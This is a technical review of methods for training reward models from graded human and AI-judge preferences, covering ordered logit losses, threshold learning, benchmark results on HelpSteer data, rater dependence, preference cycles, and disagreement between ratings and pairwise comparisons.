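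Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the score difference is again 0.7. The chance of falling below −0.5 is $\sigma(-1.2) = 0.231$, and the chance of falling below 0.5 is $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.450$, so "about equal" has probability 0.219. The probabilities of the other categories are computed in the same way.

| Judgement of A | Range of perceived difference | Probability | Push on the difference |
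|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse | Below −3 | 0.024 | −0.976 |
| Worse | −3 to −1.5 | 0.076 | −0.876 |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.132 | −0.669 |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.219 | −0.318 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.240 | 0.140 |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.219 | 0.599 |
| Much better | Above 3 | 0.091 | 0.909 |

A is better with probability 0.550, about equal with probability 0.219 and worse with probability 0.231. The half-credit rule gives 0.659, close to the Bradley-Terry value of 0.668. The model is exactly Bradley-Terry with a single threshold at zero and is the Rao-Kupper model of ties with two thresholds at $\pm\log\theta$, so thresholds of ±0.5 correspond to $\theta \approx 1.65$.

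Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the category that the annotator chose. The push in the last column is the total probability of all lower categories minus the total probability of all higher ones. For "slightly better" it is $0.450 - 0.310 = 0.140$. If the score difference were 2 instead, most of the probability would be on categories above "slightly better", and the push would be negative. Each middle category therefore keeps the score difference within a range.

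The top category has no upper threshold, and its push of 0.909 is the same as for "significantly better" with a margin of 3, because the margin loss $-\log\sigma(d - m)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the perceived difference exceeds $m$. A margin therefore treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better", with no upper limit. This gives the margin loss a partial model of how people assign strengths, although Afsharrad and colleagues object that it has none. The partial model ignores the annotator's decision not to choose a higher category.

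### Learning the thresholds

Training can adjust the thresholds together with the reward model, so developers don't need to choose them. To keep the thresholds in order, Afsharrad and colleagues start from the first one and add a positive amount, $e^{\alpha_k}$, to each threshold to get the next. Training can then change $\alpha_k$ freely.

They also propose a symmetric version, in which $\zeta_{-k} = -\zeta_k$, because swapping the two outputs should reverse the judgement without changing its strength. This reduces the number of thresholds from six to three. At a difference of $d$, "much better" has probability $\sigma(d - \zeta_3)$. After the swap the difference is $-d$, and "much worse" has probability $\sigma(\zeta_{-3} + d)$. These probabilities are equal only if $\zeta_{-3} = -\zeta_3$. Symmetry can fail if annotators favour whichever output they read first. With thresholds of −0.3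 and 0.7, for example, two outputs with equal scores would get "worse" 42.6% of the time and "better" 33.2%. Randomising the order of the outputs removes this effect from the average, so symmetry is a sensible default.

Without a further constraint, the thresholds can grow without limit. Suppose a pair has the label "slightly better", its score difference is 1, and the thresholds around it are 0.5 and 1.5. The model gives the label a probability of 0.245. Multiplying all scores and thresholds by 2 raises this to 0.462, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 0.987. If every training pair already falls in the right range, increasing the scale raises the probability of every label, so no finite scale is best. Bradley-Terry scores grow in the same way when every pair is ranked correctly. Conflicting labels for the same pair would limit the growth, because their probabilities cannot all be close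 to 1.

The remedy is to add a penalty to the loss equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds. With $\lambda = 0$, the thresholds kept growing throughout training. With $\lambda = 1$, they settled within 100,000 steps, and with $\lambda = 0.1$, they settled more slowly and in sudden jumps. Afsharrad and colleagues excluded models saved during these jumps because the models' scores were unstable.

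The penalty also stabilised the reward scores in their experiments. In theory it guarantees less than they claim, since the loss for a "much better" pair keeps falling as its score difference grows, even if the thresholds stay fixed. The size of the penalty affects the scale of the scores, and therefore the preference probabilities.

### A misnumbered loss

A second version of the method, the all-threshold loss, adds one penalty for every threshold instead of modeling the probability of each category. The penalty is large when the score difference is on the wrong side of the threshold. A difference that misses the right category by several levels is on the wrong side of several thresholds, so the loss penalizes severe errors more than small ones.

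The formula as printed has a numbering error. For a label at level $z$, it requires the score difference to be above every threshold numbered below $z$ and below all the others. For "about equal" (level 0), this correctly puts the difference between $\zeta_{-1}$ and $\zeta_1$. For "slightly better" (level 1), it gives the same range, because there is no threshold numbered 0. With thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, the loss for "slightly better" would be lowest at a difference of zero. "Better" and "much better" also get the range that belongs to the level below, while the negative levels are correct. Requiring the difference to exceed threshold $z$ as well fixes the formula for positive levels.

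The printed proofs contain the same shift, but the symmetry result still holds, as the argument above shows. If the training code also had this error, the published results for the all-threshold loss would understate how well that loss works. The main method uses a different formula with the correct ranges.

### How much a finer comparison is worth

The ordered logit model also gives a way to test the unbiasedness condition. Suppose the same annotators, with the same perceptions, use several scales to judge the pair with a difference of 0.7. They use a threshold of 0 on the binary scale and the thresholds above on the others. The five-level scale merges "better" with "much better" and "worse" with "much worse".

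| Levels | Values assigned to the labels | Average label | Difference learned from soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0.668 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.659 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.632 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.607 | 0.44 |

The average falls as the scale gets longer, so these annotators violate the condition even though their perceptions never change. The developer could choose values that restore the average for this pair, but they would not be exactly right for pairs with other score differences. The clearest advantage of an ordered logit over fixed numbers is that, with the right thresholds and enough labels, it would recover a difference of 0.70 from any of the four scales. Merging two categories only removes a threshold and doesn't change what the score difference means.

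The two models also differ in how much information a finer label provides. The next table gives the number of binary choices that would determine the score difference as precisely as one label of each kind. The middle column assumes that the developer knows the thresholds. The last column assumes that annotators are unbiased and always choose one of the two nearest values.

| Label | Ordered logit | Unbiased annotators, best case |
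|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | 1 | 1 |
| Three levels | 1.22 | 4.0 |
| Five levels | 1.42 | 16 |
| Infinitely fine | 1.50 | Unlimited |

In the ordered logit, a finer scale records an annotator's noisy perception more exactly but does not remove the noise. Even an answer on an infinitely fine scale gives only as much information as one and a half binary choices. In the best case under unbiasedness, each annotator knows how the population is divided, so one exact answer would be enough. That case is implausible because real annotators, such as the InstructGPT contractors, disagree too often. A developer who pays for labels should therefore expect a moderate gain from recording strengths, mostly from the first few levels. A second opinion on a pair would add more information than extra levels on the first, but it would also cost more.

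### Tests on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets in which people compared pairs of outputs on a seven-level scale. They started from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared the ordered logit with margins, weights and soft labels. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, using the symmetric version of the ordered logit.

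| Base model and training data | Margin | Weights | Soft labels | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
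| Zephyr-7B, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |
| Average | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | **78.5** |

The ordered logit scored highest in three of the six comparisons and had the highest average, 1.8 percentage points above weights. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and is unaffected by differences in style, it scored highest in four of six. Its average there was 63.8, compared with 62.8 for margins, the best of the simpler methods. Margins scored highest in one of the other two, for Mistral-7B trained on HelpSteer3, and the all-threshold loss did in the other.

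According to the paper, the method outperforms all the simpler ones by 2% to 5% on average. That somewhat overstates its advantage, since it leads the best simple method by between 1 and 2 points on each benchmark. Every run also used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much accuracy would vary by chance. Still, none of the simpler methods performed consistently. On the same data, soft labels ranked first among the four for one model and last for another, and a developer can't know in advance which fixed numbers will suit a new dataset.

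The symmetric version beat the version with six free thresholds in 10 of 12 comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric, but it could also mean that three thresholds are easier to learn than six. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the learned thresholds directly.

### Predicting how strong a preference is

An ordered logit can also predict the annotator's exact category. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric model chose the right one of seven categories for 29.7% of pairs, came within one level for 72.5%, and came within two for 92.9%. The paper's appendix reports much higher figures for HelpSteer3, about 55% exact and 85% within one level. The researchers also used the HelpSteer3 validation data behind these figures to choose among saved versions of each model, so the figures may be slightly too high. The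 datasets also differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. The introduction's claim of about 85% accuracy within one level matches the HelpSteer3 figure but would be too high for HelpSteer2.

The researchers also checked whether a developer could train an ordinary reward model first and fit the thresholds afterwards.

| Method on HelpSteer2 | Exact, training pairs | Exact, test pairs | Within one level, test pairs |
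|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, thresholds fitted afterwards | 27.2% | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 29.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 14.7% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Ordered logit, trained jointly | 60.2% | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Joint training did much better than the three alternatives, but two of them scored below the 14.3% expected from random guessing among seven categories on the test pairs. This suggests a problem with how the researchers fitted the thresholds, which they did on the same 8,677 pairs used to train the reward models. A reward model usually produces wider score gaps on pairs it trained on than on new ones, so thresholds fitted to the training pairs may be too far apart for the test pairs. Fitting the three or six thresholds on a few hundred separate pairs would take little extra work and make the comparison fairer. The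 experiment therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that joint training is essential.

### Error margins and noisy labels

Another analysis compared the ordered logit with a plain Bradley-Terry model that ignored preference strengths, both built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the ordered logit ranked 282 pairs wrongly, 35% fewer than the Bradley-Terry model's 433. This count depends only on which output has the higher score, so it is good evidence that recording strengths helped this model.

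Afsharrad and colleagues put more weight on the size of the errors. When the Bradley-Terry model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse output an average of 3.827 higher than the better one. For their ordered logit model, the average was 0.501, or 87% lower. They conclude that their model makes its mistakes with low confidence.

Raw score differences can't support that conclusion, because the two models may use different scales. The ordered logit's penalty on thresholds keeps its scores small, and the Bradley-Terry model has no such penalty. Multiplying every Bradley-Terry score by 0.131 would reduce its average error to 0.501 without changing any rankings. Its largest errors would shrink from about 20 to 2.6, almost the same as the ordered logit's maximum of about 2.5. The difference in error size could therefore be entirely due to scale. Dividing each error by the model's typical score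 difference would give a fairer comparison. A developer could also convert the scores to probabilities and check them against how often annotators agree. Scale does matter in reinforcement learning, where large scores can dominate training, but a developer can rescale any reward model's scores.

To test resistance to labelling mistakes, the researchers corrupted a growing share of the HelpSteer2 labels. One kind of noise moved a label up or down by one level with equal probability, and the other replaced it with a random level. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for the ordered logit, which scored 84.3 with clean labels.

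| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving every label by one level, up and down equally often, had no clear effect. This can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't turn a preference for A into a preference for B, so most of the information about which output is better remains. The paper calls this noise systematic and suggests that the learned thresholds correct for it, but shifts in both directions create no consistent bias to correct, except at the ends of the scale. A better test of that claim would make every annotator exaggerate by one level.

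Random replacement did more damage. Corrupting half the labels this way reverses only about 21% of the preferences, because only three of the seven levels favor the other response. At 25% corruption, accuracy fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench but stayed the same on RM-Bench. The researchers trained only the ordered logit on noisy labels, so we can't tell whether the ordered logit resists noise better than margins, weights or plain Bradley-Terry would.

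The score dips to 80.8 at 75% corruption and recovers to 84.6 at 100%. More noise should not make a model better, so small changes in training can produce differences of up to about 4 points, which is more than the ordered logit's average lead over the best simple method.

### Older models for graded comparisons

Statisticians applied ordinal regression to preference learning decades before Afsharrad and colleagues, who write that nobody had done so and present their method as the first principled mathematical framework for using graded preferences in reward modelling. Gerhard Tutz's *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) extends the Bradley-Terry model to responses that record the strength of a preference. It derives the extension from random utilities and includes models with ties as special cases.

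*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) discusses two types of model for graded comparisons. Its example uses a seven-level scale with strong, moderate and weak preferences in each direction and "no preference" in the middle, the same structure as the HelpSteer scale. With only two levels, the logistic versions of these models reduce to Bradley-Terry. A later review, *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), also covers methods for ordinal comparisons.

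The claim to be first is therefore too broad, even within reward modelling, since *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* had proposed a probability model for graded labels in 2024. Afsharrad and colleagues still make a narrower, useful contribution. The older models estimate one strength for each item in a fixed set, such as a list of products or sports teams, but a reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared before. The team therefore replaced the list of strengths with a neural network, trained the thresholds alongside it and tested the result on language data.

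The older work also addresses differences between annotators, which these reward models do not account for. The ordered logit above uses one set of thresholds for all annotators, but people differ in how readily they use strong words. Suppose two outputs differ by 0.7, and two annotators perceive that difference with the same amount of error. One says "much better" when the perceived difference exceeds 3, and the other when it exceeds 1.5. The first uses that label 9% of the time and the second 31%. If the two annotators judged different pairs, a model with shared thresholds would attribute part of this gap to the outputs. Agresti showed how to allow for dependence between judgements from the same rater when the same people compare every pair. Reward-model datasets rarely have that design, since each annotator usually sees only a small share of the pairs. If a dataset records who made each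 judgement, a developer could instead fit a separate threshold adjustment for each annotator.

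## Whether derived preferences match directly stated ones

Annotators who differ in how readily they say "much better" probably also differ in how strictly they rate single outputs. If one strict annotator rates both A and B, both ratings tend to be low, so they are not independent. The sum over rating categories assumes independence, so it can produce a preference that the annotators themselves would not state. Win probabilities can also be cyclic, with A favored over B, B over C, and C over A, which is hard to reconcile with a single score per output.

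### Five raters and two identical distributions

Suppose five raters each grade A and B on a five-point scale.

| Rater | Grade for A | Grade for B | Higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | B |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | B |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | A |

Five raters grade outputs A and B, and each output receives every grade once, so the two rating distributions are identical. Summing over independent pairs of grades gives each output a strict win probability of 0.40 and a tie probability of 0.20. This predicts no overall preference, but four of the five raters grade B higher.

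The error enters at one step of the derivation. The exact formula uses the joint probability that the same rater gives A a grade of $k$ and B a grade of $j$:

$$P(R_A > R_B) = \sum_{k=2}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} P(R_A = k,\ R_B = j)$$

Replacing the joint probability with $p_A(k)\,p_B(j)$ pairs every grade for A with every grade for B, including grades from different people. The result is the chance that one random rater's grade for A exceeds another's grade for B, but a developer usually wants to know how often a single rater would prefer A.

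The conflict is stronger if a sixth rater also grades A at 5 and B at 1. A is then more likely than B to reach each grade above 1, so it has the higher average however the categories are spaced. The half-credit rule gives A a preference probability of 0.625, but four of the six raters still prefer B.

The correlation between the two columns of the original table is exactly zero, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the problem. The grades are still dependent, because a rater's grade for A determines their grade for B.

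### Shared strictness

Dependence most likely comes from differences in rater leniency. Suppose a rater's impression of an output is its quality plus the rater's general leniency plus independent noise. Differences in leniency widen both rating distributions, but leniency cancels when the same rater compares the two outputs. The sum still treats leniency as noise, so the derived preference is too close to 0.5.

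Thurstone's formula gives the size of the effect. The two normal scores used earlier have means of 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 1. If leniency accounts for a share $\rho$ of each score's variance, their difference has a variance of $2(1-\rho)$, and the preference probability is $\Phi\big(0.5/\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}\big)$.

| Share of variance due to leniency | Preference if independent | Preference within one rater |
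|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.691 |
| 0.8 | 0.638 | 0.785 |
| 0.9 | 0.638 | 0.868 |

Prompts can have the same effect as lenient raters when a developer compares two systems by pooling ratings across prompts. Landesberg (2026) found in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in an AI judge's scores. If the scores were normal and one system led by half a standard deviation, pooling would give a preference probability of 0.638, while comparing the systems prompt by prompt would give 0.756.

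Independence is a safer assumption for a single AI judge that grades each output in a separate prompt, because neither grade can influence the other and the judge's overall strictness is the same for both. The assumption fails again when the developer merges several judges. Suppose a strict judge always gives A a 3 and B a 2, and a lenient one always gives A a 5 and B a 4. Both judges always prefer A, but averaging their rating distributions before applying the sum gives A a win probability of only 0.75, because the sum also compares the strict judge's 3 for A with the lenient judge's 4 for B. Computing the win probability for each judge and then averaging avoids this error.

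OPRM partly avoids mismatches between derived and stated preferences because it learns from choices, not from observed ratings. If 78.5% of annotators prefer A, training can adjust the two predicted rating distributions until the preference probability derived from them is 0.785. These distributions may be narrower or further apart than those of the ratings people would give, but the preference probability can still be right.

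To detect dependence between a rater's grades for two outputs, a developer needs both grades, labeled with the rater's identity. The developer can then compare the share of raters who graded A higher with the sum from the separate distributions. If the two differ greatly, the sum is misleading. Also asking each rater to choose between the outputs directly would show how they resolve ties and whether they compare outputs by the same standards they use to grade them.

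### How preferences can form a cycle

Even when ratings are independent, win probabilities can fail to give a consistent ranking of outputs. In the earlier nine-point example, F beats G, G beats H and H beats F, each with probability 5/9.

Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce these probabilities, because the three log-odds around the circle would have to cancel:

$$(r_F - r_G) + (r_G - r_H) + (r_H - r_F) = 0$$

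Here each preference has odds of 5 to 4, so each of the three terms would have to be 0.223, for a total of 0.669. If the three pairs are equally common in training, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three outputs the same score. The average loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.687 for a model that predicted the true probabilities. A developer who watched only the loss would probably miss the cycle.

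Stronger cycles can occur on a five-point scale. As before, C always gets a 3, while D gets a 2 with probability 60% and a 5 with probability 40%. Suppose E gets a 1 with probability 40% and a 4 with probability 60%. Then C beats D 60% of the time, D beats E 64% of the time, and E beats C 60% of the time. With three outputs and independent ratings, the weakest preference in a cycle cannot exceed about 61.8%, so this example is close to the limit.

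### Real preferences or a defect

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three answers X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. This might happen if the three groups care most about accuracy, brevity and tone respectively. A model that puts the answers in a single order would get at least one of these majority preferences wrong.

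A cycle is still a problem for training, because reinforcement learning needs one reward for each output. A developer who replaced an answer whenever a new one usually beat it would go from G to F, then to H, then back to G, even though each step would look like an improvement. OPRM's reward scores would avoid this loop, but only by rating all three outputs equally.

Research on AI judges usually treats cycles as errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) holds that a rational judge's preferences should form a ranking that allows ties. It measures incoherence as the smallest number of pairwise verdicts that must change to produce such a ranking. The F, G and H cycle needs one change. This standard is reasonable for one judge applying one rubric, but it doesn't fit verdicts pooled from people with different priorities.

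Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often AI judges break this kind of order. They collected answers from a range of language models to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user queries. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, with their positions swapped the second time, and the team recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. They then counted the sets of four or five answers that contained at least one contradiction.

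| Judge | Sets of four | Sets of five | Sets of five, probabilities combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

The rates rise with the size of the set partly because larger sets offer more chances for a contradiction. Four answers form four triples, and five form ten. If contradictions were spread evenly, the figures for Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o would correspond to only about 2% to 3% of triples.

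Most of the contradictions involve ties, not full cycles. Typically, a judge calls A and B equal, calls B and C equal, and then prefers A to C. This counts as a violation, even though it is what we would expect from a judge who can't perceive small differences. For example, if three answers have true scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, a judge who can't perceive differences below 0.5 will report two ties and one preference. The Rao-Kupper model of ties predicts this pattern from perfectly ordered scores, so the pattern is weak evidence that a judge's preferences are incoherent.

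The last column shows the effect of replacing the two verdicts with probabilities. For each pair, Wang and colleagues added the judge's probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss across the two orders and chose the outcome with the largest total. Contradictions fell by about two thirds or more for every judge. Breaking ties at random would not have worked as well, because three coin flips among three equal answers produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Agreement with the reference labels also rose, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o, so the method recovered some information about the pairs.

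Random noise can create cycles in single verdicts even when the underlying preferences have none. A developer who finds a cycle can check for this by repeating the three comparisons many times. If each preference stays clearly above 0.5, the cycle is a stable feature of the judge or the population. If the preferences move towards 0.5, the outputs are probably close in quality.

### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

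Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and pairwise preferences for responses from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. GPT-3.5-Turbo graded responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and separately chose between pairs, which gave about 42,000 pairs with both kinds of judgement. Human annotators did the same for 500 pairs. The researchers then derived preferences from the grades by treating the higher-graded response in each pair as the preferred one.

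The two formats reportedly disagree about 60% of the time, including cases where one format gives a tie and the other a winner. Adding up the published cells separates these cases from reversals, where the two formats pick opposite winners.

| Outcome | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Tie in ratings only | 29.7% | 27.5% |
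| Tie in comparisons only | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Outright reversals are much rarer than the headline suggests, but agreement is still poor. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one only 62% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 66% for people. The two formats matched in 42% of all pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 41% for people, compared with about 38% and 33% for two unrelated sets of judgements with the same proportions of ties and wins.

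Disagreement between annotators explains part of the mismatch between human ratings and human comparisons. Thirteen annotators gave the ratings and thirteen, apparently different people, gave the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between a fourth annotator's comparisons and the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side declared a tie. Agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, was 63.1%. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the second is based on two group verdicts, which should be less noisy than one person's. Still, switching formats seems to have lowered agreement little more than switching annotators did.

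Another experiment in the study gives better evidence that the setting matters. Annotators saw two responses together but graded each from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between them. Preferences derived from these grades disagreed with those from separate grading in 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing another response therefore seems to change the grades annotators give, even when they aren't asked for a preference.

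The reason is less clear. The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* gives an example in which annotators rated a dense response higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. A worked example in the main text shows the opposite pattern, with annotators favouring the dense response when comparing but marking it down when rating. Two examples are too few to establish which qualities annotators favour in each format.

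The format people used to evaluate responses also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. They measured how often the picks beat responses from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. When people compared responses directly, the ratings model's picks had a win rate 5.3 points higher than a random Alpaca response, and the comparison model's picks had one 11.2 points higher. When people graded responses separately, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. The comparison model's lead under direct comparison is substantial, but the ratings model's lead under separate grading is too small to show that ratings favour the model trained on them.

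The TrustJudge experiments found less disagreement, using newer judges and a five-point scale. The conflict rate was 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. Like the 60% figure, these rates include pairs with a tie in only one format, so they don't measure how often the judge reversed its preference. Wang and colleagues balanced their dataset so that every score level was equally common. Pairs with a wide gap in quality are easier to judge consistently, so conflict rates could be higher for the closely matched outputs that developers usually have to choose between.

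The conflict rates fell to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 22.6% for GPT-4o when the judge's single grade on a five-point scale was replaced with the average of its rating distribution on a 100-point scale. Lost detail in the grades therefore explains only part of the mismatch. Two averages are almost never equal, so nearly every pair that the judge calls equal in a direct comparison still counts as a conflict.

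Training a model for another skill can make its judgements less consistent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning, had a conflict rate of 58.8%, compared with 29.7% for Llama-3.1-8B itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics may have weakened its ability to judge, but one pair of models can't confirm this. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was more consistent than the 27-billion-parameter version, so larger models aren't always more consistent.

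### What direct comparison recovers from tied scores

Landesberg tests whether a judge that gives two responses the same score could still state a preference between them if asked. The main dataset has 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt came with four ordinary responses from Llama models and one deliberately bad response. GPT-5 scored each response separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

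The judge used only about 20 of the scale's 101 values. It gave two ordinary responses to the same prompt identical scores 66.5% of the time, while the reference labels tied in only 16.1% of pairs. Picking the highest-scoring of the four responses, with ties broken at random, found the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. This selection captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones, a measure Landesberg calls recovery.

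The correlation between scores and reference labels was 0.47 over the whole dataset but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts get better answers than others, and a judge whose scores reflect this difference can have an acceptable overall correlation even if it cannot tell which answer to a given prompt is best.

GPT-5 then compared 7,000 pairs directly.

| Method | Ties | Correct when not tied | Correct, with half credit for ties | Recovery |
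|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The most informative subset is the 3,662 pairs for which the scores tied but the reference labels did not. Direct comparison produced a winner for 97.9% of them, and its accuracy was 78.5%, compared with the 50% expected from breaking the ties at random. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with a small difference in reference quality to 94.1% for those with a large one, as expected if GPT-5 was perceiving real differences. GPT-5 could therefore often tell apart responses that it had scored equally.

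This is due less to the number of levels than to GPT-5's tendency to give responses to the same prompt the same few values. In a simulation from the same study, moving from continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Forcing GPT-5's scores onto a 20-level scale in another experiment changed almost nothing, because they were already that coarse.

Three features of the design limit the result. The reference labels are stored scores, used as a proxy for true quality. Of the 7,000 pairs, 500 contrast an ordinary response with a deliberately bad one. These easy pairs raise accuracy for both methods, though they would account for few of the ties. Finally, the comparison prompt included an instruction to avoid ties unless the responses were truly indistinguishable, but the scoring prompt did not.

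The experiment also compared direct choices with single scores, not with averages from the judge's rating distribution, which earlier studies found could break many ties. A smaller test with 500 prompts came closer to using such averages by taking the mean of five sampled scores per response. This cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

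### Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons

The HelpSteer2-Preference project tested ratings and pairwise preferences as training data, using responses that annotators had both rated and compared. Three to five people judged most pairs.

The formats agreed closely here. The correlation between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness grades was 0.90. Strong preferences went with a difference of three or four grades 93.4% of the time. Only 7.4% of pairs showed no overall preference despite different helpfulness grades. The contrast with *Peering Through Preferences* probably reflects the procedure as much as annotator quality. These annotators graded both responses just before comparing them, so they could easily keep their answers consistent. The researchers also averaged only the three most similar preferences for each pair, which removed outliers.

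For training, they dropped pairs with wide disagreement or an average preference near zero, which left 7,118 pairs, 352 of them for validation. All the models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margins | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with weights for strength | 92.7 |
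| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

Regression beat the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch by 0.3 points, which is too small a gap to settle which format is better. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and argue that using all the information in the labels matters more than the format. Their results support this, since weighting each preference by its strength improved the Bradley-Terry model by 1.2 points.

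To combine the formats, the researchers trained the regression model first and then continued with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss, which added 0.7 points to the regression model's score. The gain might come from the two formats recording different things, as the researchers suggest, or partly from the additional labels. The other two losses did not help. Continuing with plain Bradley-Terry training lowered accuracy to 92.7, and continuing with margins left it at 93.0. The last row uses ExPO, a technique that extends the change in the model's weights between the two stages further in the same direction, and this added another 0.4 points to the weighted model's score.

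The final model ranked first among more than 140 reward models on RewardBench on 1 October 2024. That rank is now only of historical interest, but the comparison between formats is still useful because it used the same base model and responses for each format.

In early experiments, the project's researchers also trained Bradley-Terry models on preferences derived from differences between grades. They describe these models as comparatively lacklustre but give no figures. One reason may be that many pairs have equal grades but a stated preference, which is lost when the grades are subtracted.

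### When comparisons are the less reliable format

In a direct comparison, the order of the responses can affect the choice, a problem that grading each response separately avoids. In *Peering Through Preferences*, the comparison prompt made GPT-3.5-Turbo choose one of two responses, and the researchers recorded a tie if the choice changed when they swapped the order. They describe these ties as hedging, but the ties made up 47.1% of all pairs, close to the 50% that random choices would produce. Many of the mismatches between ratings and comparisons in that study may therefore come from unreliable comparisons.

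Human annotators seem much less sensitive to order. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The helpfulness ratings favored the second response by about the same amount, so that response may have been better slightly more often.

Comparisons can also magnify superficial differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added distracting features to responses, such as an assertive tone, extra length or flattery, and instructed AI judges to assess only how well the responses followed instructions. The added features reversed direct comparisons more often than preferences derived from separate scores. When responses were matched for quality, the judges did not call ties in comparisons but often gave identical scores when grading separately. Ties were correct for these responses, so separate grading was more accurate even though it picked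 fewer winners. The low tie rate for GPT-5's comparisons in Landesberg's study calls for the same caution, since forcing a choice is useful only if one response is better.

A method that does better on single pairs won't necessarily make a better choice from a larger set. Landesberg also had two judges select the best of four responses, either by scoring each one or by comparing all six pairs.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from scores | Recovery from comparisons |
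|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparisons did worse for both judges and used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5's recovery from scores was almost four times its 21.0% in the main benchmark, so the 40 prompts or their labels must have been very different. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts in the same study, ranking responses by the available comparisons gave a recovery of 51.3%, compared with 20.7% for scores. But only 0.02% of those prompts had all six comparisons, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. A developer who plans to choose among several outputs should test both methods on sets of the same size.

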